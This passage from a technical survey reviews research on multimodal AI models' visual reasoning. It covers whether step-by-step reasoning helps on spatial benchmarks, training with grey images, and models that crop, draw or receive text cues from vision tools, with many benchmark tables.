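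Writing out steps lowered accuracy during the test and also made training less effective. When Li and colleagues gave the thinking-trained models an empty thinking section at test time, accuracy on CV-Bench and the puzzles rose but stayed well below that of models trained without thinking. Training the 2B model to answer first and explain afterwards gave 73.7% on CV-Bench, about halfway between the other two results. These results all come from models with 7B parameters or fewer, and stronger models may write more useful steps.

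Some later work has adopted the less compute-intensive option of training without step-by-step reasoning. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) uses this form of reinforcement learning by default to classify images.

Jigsaw puzzles gave similar results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Jigsaw-R1*, cut photographs into pieces, shuffled them, and trained models to identify the original relative position of two pieces. Qwen2.5-VL-7B began at chance on two-piece puzzles and reached 97.8% with written thinking and 98.9% without. The researchers then tested it on four other sets of visual questions:

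| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With written thinking | Answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Before jigsaw training | 65.6% | 80.0% |
| After jigsaw training | 72.0% | 80.1% |

Training raised the model's score in the left column by 6.4 points, but the trained model with thinking still scored eight points lower than the untrained model answering directly. The gain alone therefore doesn't show that training improved the model's visual reasoning. Much of the eight-point gap came from one counting test, on which the trained model scored 66.0% and the untrained model 92.5%. GPT-4.1, which had no jigsaw training, scored about 74% with or without thinking.

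During training, the answers also became less connected to the steps. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check whether the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-3B agreed with its final answer, and agreement fell as accuracy rose. InternVL2.5-2B gradually stopped reasoning and often put only the answer in its thinking section. Li and colleagues also found replies whose final answer contradicted the one in the thinking section, and the final answer was right much more often. This is the opposite of the failure in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, where models followed false statements they had written. A reward for the answer alone does not encourage consistency between the steps and the answer, and a model can even earn more reward by ignoring poor steps.

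### Learning from grey images

Much of the gain from reinforcement learning on image questions may not depend on the images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with diagrams, then repeated the training with a plain grey image in place of every diagram. They tested both versions with the real diagrams. From a starting accuracy of 17.5%, the model gained 23.8 points when trained with diagrams and 12.5 points when trained with grey images. For the 7B model, training with grey images gave nearly four fifths of the gain from training with diagrams.

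Neither 3B version improved by more than four points when tested without the diagrams, so what they had become better at was answering questions with diagrams. About half of that improvement didn't require seeing a diagram during training. The share was about the same on questions where the original model already gave a readable answer, so better formatting doesn't explain it.

Longer training even made perception worse. After 400 steps with real images, accuracy on the geometry problems had risen to about 44%, but success at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate had fallen from 45.5% to about 41%.

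Ye and colleagues then designed questions that a model can't answer without using the image. One asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, and a second version of the plot moves that point sideways, which changes the answer but not the question. Training on such questions raised the 7B model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots more crowded than any it had trained on. Training on grey versions gave essentially no improvement. In an earlier pilot, fine-tuning on answers that always matched the image had also restored one model's use of it. Whether a model learns to use the image therefore depends on whether the reward requires it.

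### Thirteen spatial benchmarks

By 2026 there were enough open reasoning-trained models to compare with the model they were built from. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* tests 17 models, including eight reasoning-trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 13 spatial benchmarks. Seven of the benchmarks mostly concern positions in a single image, and six involve depth, several viewpoints or movement. Jin and colleagues had found that reasoning training improved open models little on average, but half of their tasks were reasoning tasks, whereas these benchmarks are all spatial.

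The step-by-step prompt told a model to write out its thinking before the answer. Each reasoning-trained model received the version it had trained on. Across the ordinary open models, step-by-step prompting lowered average accuracy by about three points. The results for the Qwen2.5-VL-7B family, in percent, were:

| Model | Step by step | Direct prompt | Chose "cannot determine" for a grey image, step by step |
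|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (backbone) | 59.7 | 62.7 | 43.4 |
| Vision-G1 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 25.3 |
| ThinkLite | 62.6 | 62.7 | 36.0 |
| GThinker | 62.5 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| TreeVGR | 61.1 | 62.6 | 11.4 |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0 | 62.2 | 47.7 |
| ViGoRL | 60.7 | 62.5 | 31.0 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 7.3 |
| R1-Onevision | 46.9 | 47.8 | 11.2 |

Kancheti and colleagues emphasize that seven of the eight reasoning-trained models, using their own step-by-step prompts, failed to beat the backbone's direct score of 62.7%. Two of the seven, ThinkLite and GThinker, fell short by less than 0.2 points, and six of the eight beat the backbone's step-by-step score. As with the jigsaw puzzles, most of the training made written reasoning less harmful to accuracy but no better than a direct answer.

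Some gains are also not visible in the averages. TreeVGR, a model trained for spatial reasoning, scored 44.3% on MindCube, a test that combines several views of a scene, while the backbone scored 35.1% when it answered directly. Reasoning step by step lowered the backbone's score by 7.7 points on CV-Bench's questions about depth and distance but raised it by 1.7 points on 3DSRBench, another test of three-dimensional relations.

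The direct prompt is a weak point. It describes a user asking a question and an assistant solving it, and then includes an instruction to give the letter and text of an option. It does not forbid reasoning, so some of the "direct" replies may contain steps.

### A blank picture and a way out

For the last column of the table, Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with a grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was then the correct choice. The backbone chose it 76.4% of the time with the direct prompt and 43.4% with the step-by-step prompt. Seven of the eight reasoning-trained models chose it even less often.

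In one example, ViGoRL was given a blank image and a question about where a cave was in relation to some trees. Its output placed the cave entrance at the bottom of the image, gave coordinates for it, and concluded that it was below the trees. Caves are usually below trees, so the answer is a sensible guess, but the output presented it as an observation.

Some of the prompts made guessing more likely. ViGoRL's own prompt tells it to pick the most relevant option when the correct answer is unclear, and the prompt for one benchmark forbids replying that there is insufficient information. Comparing the backbone's answers under its two prompts is more reliable, because those prompts differ only in the request to think first. This request makes the model much less likely to answer that it can't tell, but the comparison doesn't show that the model ignores real images.

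In a simpler version without the extra option, the backbone scored 38.6% on the grey images, the same as guessing. Seven of the eight reasoning-trained models scored between 41% and 45%, so they had become somewhat better at answering from the question alone. Vision-G1, the only one to beat the backbone with real images, also scored highest on the grey images. Its 0.6-point lead with real images may therefore come partly from better guessing.

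### The trigger sentence in models that reason by default

Kancheti and colleagues also tried both prompts on five GPT models:

| Model | Direct prompt | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 65.6% | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.4% | 67.8% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 69.0% | −0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.8% | 69.9% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | 60.6% | −1.2 |

The differences are small and go both ways. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that these models avoid the damage because they write less. GPT-5-mini's steps were about 350 characters long, compared with 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. But the GPT-5 models normally reason in hidden text before they reply, so the 350 characters may be only the visible part. If so, a change of about a point would be expected.

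In models that reason by default, an instruction like "Let's think step by step" can still affect how much of the reasoning is visible and what format it takes. The format affects the performance of models trained on a particular one. GThinker scored 62.5% with its own elaborate prompt, which includes a final check of visual cues, and 59.6% with a generic request to think first.

Prompting a model trained to reason for direct answers often fails to produce a usable baseline. *Think or Not?* (2025) reports that a model told to skip thinking on simple questions still wrote out its full reasoning. GThinker, when prompted to answer directly, often produced blank lines until it reached the length limit, and its score fell by 23 points. That drop mostly reflects the model's lost ability to answer in any other format, so it greatly overstates the benefit of reasoning.

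Another method is to fill in the thinking section in advance so that the model goes straight to its answer. *Learning When to Think* (2025) did this with a text-only model on mathematics problems, using a thinking section that contained only an ellipsis. The replies still averaged about 4,700 tokens because the model worked through the problems in the answer section. A stricter baseline also has to limit the answer, as Ariel and colleagues did. This works with open models, but developers of closed ones may offer only a low reasoning setting, and the comparison is then fairly described as "less reasoning against more".

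Even a strict baseline, in which a model trained to reason must answer directly, can understate how well direct answering works, because the training discouraged it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, forcing the model to leave its thinking section empty gave worse results than training the same backbone without thinking. A forced direct answer shows how much a finished model depends on its steps. Testing whether it was worth training the model to write those steps requires comparing it with the backbone answering directly or, better, with a second model trained from that backbone on the same data but rewarded for direct answers.

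The choice of prompt would matter less if a model could determine when to write steps. Li and colleagues left this choice to training, and each model learned to either always or never write steps on a given task. The 7B model always wrote them for mathematics and never for puzzles, while the 2B model never wrote them. *Think or Not?* trains a model to choose whether to write steps for each question, and *ThinkWise* (2026) continues this work with rewards based on each question's visual demands and difficulty.

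## Models that crop, mark or draw images while they reason

Writing a rationale gives an end-to-end model more text to work from, but no new view of the image. Showing it the same image again only produces the same vectors. Since 2025, a growing number of models have been able to request an image operation, such as a crop, partway through a rationale and continue with the resulting image as further input.

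This partly merges the two designs. The model requests the operation through a tool call, as in VisProg and ViperGPT, but it also takes the image as input and interprets the result.

### Reading a small sign

Suppose a user gives a model a 4,000 by 4,000 pixel photograph of a street and asks when the bakery opens. The hours are on a sign in the door, 120 pixels wide. An encoder like Gemma 3's first shrinks the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels, which leaves the sign about 27 pixels wide. Each of the 256 visual tokens covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so the sign is about half as wide as that square, and the hours are almost certainly illegible.

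The door is much larger than the sign, so the model may still be able to locate it. It writes that the hours are probably on the door and requests a crop of the 400-pixel square around it. Enlarged to 896 pixels, this crop makes the sign 269 pixels wide, or nearly five tokens. If the crop contains the letter box and not the sign, the model can request another. With u for an image operation and the other letters as before, the loop is:

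(r₁, u₁) = f(I, q)

I₁ = u₁(I)

(r₂, u₂) = f(I, q, r₁, u₁, I₁)

It continues in this way until the model writes an answer instead of requesting an operation.

A ViperGPT program for the same question might find the bakery, find a sign within that crop, and query a vision model for the opening time. If the detector returned the sign above the shop, which shows only its name, the program would probably still request the opening time because it was written in advance, and the vision model might return a made-up one. When a model crops images while it reasons, its second request can depend on what the first crop contained.

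The loop can also fail. The model has to choose where to crop when the target is barely visible in the original image, and if it misreads the crop, it adds another false statement to the rationale.

A crop also can't add information that the photograph lacks. It helps when the visual tokens lost a detail that the photograph contains, as with the sign. Some encoders, including Qwen2.5-VL's, produce more tokens for larger images, so with these encoders a crop may largely repeat what the model already had.

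### o3, o4-mini and later models

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (April 2025) presented o3 and o4-mini, the first widely released models to work this way. They could crop, zoom in on and rotate a user's image as part of their internal chain of thought, without separate specialised models. For example, if a user photographed a page upside down, the model could turn it the right way up. This approach scored 95.7% on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photographs.

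That score doesn't isolate the effect of the image operations. OpenAI ran the two models at high reasoning effort and compared them with its earlier models, which differed in other ways too. It also reported that the models sometimes made redundant tool calls and wrote overly long chains of thought. They could misread an image even when the tool calls had advanced the reasoning correctly. On repeated attempts at the same problem, they could try different approaches, some of which led to wrong answers. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT and deprecated them in its API.

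Developers of the frontier models of late 2026 publish few scores that show how much tools help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate small buttons and other elements in screenshots of professional software. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, Claude Fable 5 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. There are no matching scores with tools, but zooming could add at most 7.3 points to GPT-6 Astra's score.

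Some models have been scored both with and without tools on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. On its reasoning questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 88.9% without tools and 93.5% with them, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.5% and 89.9%. The newer model gained fewer points but had fewer errors to correct. Tools removed about two fifths of its errors and nearly half of the older model's. Differences in training can't explain these gains because each comparison uses a single model, but the tools may include calculation in code as well as image operations.

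### Fixed tools, code and generated images

Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, divide these methods into three forms. Their running example is a model that has to work out how to fit a larger sofa into a cluttered room:

| Form | What the model does about the sofa | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools | Calls an object detector and a distance estimator, and learns that the gap is 1.5 metres while the sofa needs 2.0 | Only the tools provided |
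| Written code | Writes a Python script that draws a floor plan and tries out arrangements | Needs a separate system to run the code |
| Generated images | Produces a picture of the rearranged room and checks whether the sofa blocks a path | Expensive and potentially unreliable |

Su and colleagues rank the forms by increasing autonomy but don't treat the most autonomous form as always best. For example, a model should simply measure the doorway to find out whether the sofa fits through it.

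They also argue that a physically impossible plan will produce a visibly nonsensical picture, which would alert the model to its mistake. But an image generator could draw the sofa slightly too small, and the result would look normal. A generated picture is a guess about the room, whereas a crop or a measurement comes from the original photograph.

Claude outputs only text, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so any altered image in its reasoning has to come from a tool or from code it writes.

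Some models generate internal vectors as reasoning steps instead of a finished picture. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* describes two such methods. Mirage (unrelated to the study of the same name by Asadi and colleagues) trains a model to produce vectors that represent an imagined image and to continue reasoning from them. Built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scored 88.0% on the jigsaw task in the BLINK perception benchmark, the best result up to then. Aurora uses discrete codes that approximate, for example, a map of distances. It scored 60.7% on a harder version of BLINK's depth task. Both methods involve extra training, so it's unclear from these scores alone whether the vectors caused any improvement. People also can't inspect the vectors the way they can inspect a cropped image.

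### Gains from tools and gains from training

Training a model to use image operations usually involves thousands of difficult visual questions. Practice on these questions might improve the model even if the operations contribute nothing.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the two effects for cropping and zooming. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning on about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images. At 21 points during training, they tested each model with and without the tool on six benchmarks. The change in accuracy since the start then splits into two parts:

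change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the tool's advantage

Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over the whole of training and found that the change in accuracy without the tool made up 70% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 78% for Qwen3-VL. For Qwen3-VL, which its developers had already trained to crop and zoom, the remaining 22% came from a shrinking of the tool's advantage, because accuracy without the tool rose faster than accuracy with it.

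In scores that appear to predate the extra training, access to the tool raised Qwen3-VL's average accuracy from 53.0% to 61.2%. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 48.4% to 42.2%, because that model had no explicit training with the tool.

As a control, Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the cropping tool. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. Training with crops therefore made the models no better at answering without them than ordinary training did.

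The tool's advantage at any point in training is the share of answers it corrects minus the share it spoils. Training mostly reduced the number of spoiled answers. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong when the tool was available. The model had not used the tool on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of these and judged that it should have used the tool on 82. On the 99 questions where it did use the tool, 52 crops were wrong. Another 37 showed enough evidence, but the model still gave the wrong answer. Better cropping would therefore leave many of these errors uncorrected.

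When cropping did correct an answer, the model had usually used its crops the way a person would to solve the problem. Two students and Gemini-3-Pro reviewed the corrections, and all three agreed that this was true of 93.0% of Qwen3-VL's 187 corrections and 63.4% of Qwen2.5-VL's 82.

Models that write code to change images give similar results. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, tested two of them, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, first as released and then with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a text-only reasoner, which still received the images, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on data from DeepEyesV2's training pool. A larger model had rewritten the tool steps in that data as ordinary reasoning. Some of the results, in percent, were:

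| Benchmark | DeepEyesV2 | DeepEyesV2, tools forbidden | Thyme | Thyme, tools forbidden | Text-only reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 82.2 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 |
| TreeBench: real-world scenes | 41.5 | 33.1 | 38.8 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| ChartQA | 88.1 | 83.3 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 83.4 |
| MathVerse: mathematics | 52.2 | 48.6 | 47.3 | 41.6 | 51.6 |
| WeMath: mathematics | 37.8 | 43.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 46.3 |

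DeepEyesV2 scored 8.4 points lower on TreeBench when it was not allowed to use tools, but the text-only reasoner scored slightly higher than DeepEyesV2 did with tools. DeepEyesV2 had therefore come to depend on a tool-use format that different training could replace. However, the comparison may favour the text-only reasoner, because a larger model rewrote its training data and could have passed on some of its own ability.

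Guo and colleagues emphasize that 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were also solved by at least one of the two alternatives without tools. The figure for Thyme was 96.0%. This measure gives the alternatives two chances at each problem and has no baseline for how many of the same problems a second run with tools would solve.

With tools, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. On the questions where DeepEyesV2 used a tool, 9.3% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 9.4% from right to wrong, compared with the same model when tools were forbidden. Thyme's figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. The clearest exception was Thyme on mathematical reasoning, where the figures were 22.0% and 3.3%. However, it used tools on only 123 of those problems, and code can help there by calculating as well as by changing an image.

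A tool call can also add no new information. When asked what material a glove was made of, one agent wrote code that only reloaded and displayed the original photograph.

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, removed the returned images during training as well as testing. In their version, called TextCall, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still wrote the request for a crop, but received a short text in place of the image, stating that the output had been skipped. Averaging their scores on six main benchmarks gives:

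| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training, answering directly | 73.9% |
| No extra training, with tools | 60.8% |
| Trained on 65,000 examples with returned images | 69.8% |
| Trained on the same number without returned images | 71.2% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the written request. A request to crop the lower-left corner and inspect a handbag specifies a place and an object, and the model still has the visual tokens for that place. In one example about a motorcyclist's helmet, both versions wrote nearly the same crop request and correctly answered that the helmet was white, though only one received the crop.

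But the original model, answering directly, scored higher than either trained version. Training helped the model cope with a tool format that had initially lowered its score by 13 points. Since it didn't improve on direct answering, the experiment can't show what returned images contribute when a tool does. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to current training data and benchmarks, and say tests are needed in which the request alone isn't enough.

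Practice with tools may still help a little. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that an agent that had no tools in training or testing scored 58.1%, 1.1 points below an agent that used tools early in training and later stopped. According to *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most earlier systems make at most about one tool call per question. In its experiments, other training methods also produced agents that often answered before using the tool, so the new image could not inform the answer.

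*Tool-to-Self* (2026) trains a model to reproduce a tool's output and then answer without the tool. On 13 benchmarks, this model outperformed most tool-using methods and used much less compute. However, it can reproduce only as much of the tool's output as it can recover from its original encoding of the image. The bakery sign would be hard because the original visual tokens retain almost none of its text.

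These experiments mainly used open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the results may not extend to the strongest closed models. When the image was swapped for one that contradicted their rationale, some of those closed models answered from the new image, so they might also make better use of a crop returned to them.

### Supplied and requested drawings

Unlike cropping, drawing can add something to a picture, such as an auxiliary line in a geometry problem. *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (2025) introduced MIRA, a benchmark of 546 problems in 20 tasks where such drawings should help. In the original version, GPT-5 scored 16.5% when answering directly, and no model scored above 20%.

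MIRA has three conditions. The model answers directly, reasons step by step in text, or receives intermediate images that people prepared for the problem. The version presented at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, includes newer models. In the table, each cell gives the scores for direct answers, text steps and supplied images, in percent:

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B |
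|---|---|---|---|
| Which pocket a billiard ball enters | 23.8 / 9.5 / 100.0 | 33.3 / 42.9 / 95.2 | 23.8 / 19.0 / 95.2 |
| Which two shapes overlap most | 40.0 / 43.3 / 96.7 | 53.3 / 40.0 / 66.7 | 50.0 / 23.3 / 66.7 |
| Reading a mirrored clock | 23.3 / 23.3 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 70.0 / 73.3 | 16.7 / 10.0 / 16.7 |
| Unfolding a cube | 19.2 / 23.1 / 65.4 | 38.5 / 26.9 / 23.1 | 15.4 / 7.7 / 57.7 |
| Folding a paper airplane | 20.0 / 12.0 / 8.0 | 24.0 / 24.0 / 32.0 | 16.0 / 16.0 / 24.0 |

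The supplied images greatly improved scores in billiards, where text steps helped only one of the three models. But when an image shows the ball's path, the model only has to read off the pocket, so part of the gain comes from work that a person has already done. MIRA tests only whether a model can use a good drawing that a person has made. The drawings didn't help on a tiling puzzle, where all the models scored zero in all three conditions.

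Individual scores warrant some caution because the tasks average 27 problems each, so one answer changes a score by nearly four points. *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* also lists the same nine GPT-4.1-mini scores for two different groups of tasks in its supplementary tables, which is almost certainly a copying error.

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, tested drawings that the models themselves requested. Their benchmark has 1,200 problems in 12 categories, from geometry and chemistry to robot manipulation. To exclude problems that could be solved from a caption, they had one model write a detailed caption with the question in mind and another try to answer from it five times. They dropped any problem that the second model answered correctly at least three times, so the remaining problems are ones on which a caption pipeline usually fails.

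Each model worked under four conditions. It reasoned in text, planned drawing actions that nobody carried out, received the drawings it had requested, or received plausible but misleading ones. An action might be to highlight an object or draw a line at given coordinates. Overall accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | Text steps | Actions planned only | Requested drawings | Misleading drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
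| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Only o3 did best with the requested drawings, and only by 0.3 points. The largest loss was in geometry, where drawing auxiliary lines ought to help most. GPT-5.5 scored 81% with text steps, 60% when it planned actions, and 46% when it received the drawings. Most of that loss came before it received any drawing, so having to plan in a special format must itself have lowered the score.

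To find where the process failed, Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score one key step in each attempt from 0 to 1. The chosen actions were almost always relevant, with averages from 0.96 to 0.99. The drawings followed the requests much less faithfully, at 0.59 to 0.63. Use of the returned image scored between 0.69 and 0.87. Yan and colleagues conclude that faithful drawing is the clearest bottleneck. Two people checked 240 attempts and rated 70.2% of the faithfulness judgements as reasonable and 92.9% as at least partly reasonable.

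However, a separate rendering system made the drawings, so the low scores reflect that system more than the tested models. Exact drawing code might do better, but better rendering would not necessarily raise accuracy much. Compared with planning alone, completely unfaithful drawings lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on flat diagrams and 9.3 points on three-dimensional scenes. Fully faithful drawings lowered it by 1.2 points on flat diagrams and raised it by 0.3 points on three-dimensional scenes.

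The models did use the drawings they received. On three-dimensional scenes, average accuracy across the four models was 63.6% with the requested drawings and 50.0% with misleading ones. An image can evidently influence a model's answer without making it more accurate than it would be with no image.

### Tool output as pixels or text

Many vision tools return images that are hard to interpret, such as depth maps, in which brightness represents distance. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (April 2026) tests whether a model does better when a program turns this output into structured text, which the paper calls a Perception Program.

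The program divides the depth map into a grid. It lists each cell's position and its smallest and largest depth values, and states which of two neighbouring cells is in front, the kind of relation that the caption "two mugs on a shelf" left out. For questions about how a camera moved, another tool estimates the motion between two pictures, and the program labels each cell "left" or "right". The model receives this text along with the original images and the question.

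The experiment covered six BLINK tasks, with the harder version for depth. Averaging the published scores gives:

| Model | Images only | With raw tool output | With text cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 59.7% | 60.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 66.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.2% | 59.2% | 79.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 55.7% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 42.8% | 45.0% | 54.3% |

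Raw tool output changed the averages by at most about two points, while text cues raised them by 12 to 27 points compared with the images alone. The three smaller models also received one worked example, so only the results for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are zero-shot.

A further test suggests that GPT-5 Mini can't read a depth map accurately. After seeing five examples, the model had to write the text cues itself from the map. Its ordering of near and far cells was reasonable on a three-by-three grid but almost unrelated to the true order on finer grids. When GPT-5 Mini answered depth questions from its own cues, accuracy stayed at about 50%, whereas with the program's cues, accuracy rose as the grid became finer.

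A more elaborate system around the model made little difference. Visual Sketchpad, which lets a language model call vision tools and work with the resulting images, averaged 63.7% on the depth task with GPT-5 Mini. Replacing some of the tools' image output with text cues raised the average to 81.5%, the same score GPT-5 Mini got with text cues but without Visual Sketchpad.

The text condition changes the format and also leaves the model fewer calculations to do, which accounts for part of the large gain. For the jigsaw task, the raw output was two pictures, each completed with one of the candidate pieces. The text instead gave numerical scores for how well each piece's edges matched, so the model could choose the higher number. The text condition also included the coordinates of the marked points that the questions ask about.

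The text contained the quantities that the questions required, as did the exact scene records that Nagar and colleagues gave to Flan-T5, so the result does not mean that any description is better than pixels. Here a real tool measured the quantities, but a person had chosen a suitable tool and summary for each task. If the tool makes a mistake, the text will contain it, although the model can sometimes check the text against the original image.

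Text is therefore the better format when someone knows in advance what to measure and has a reliable tool for it. A new image is better for open-ended questions because it keeps details that no one planned to measure. For example, an enlarged crop of the door might show when the bakery opens, but a list of depths wouldn't.
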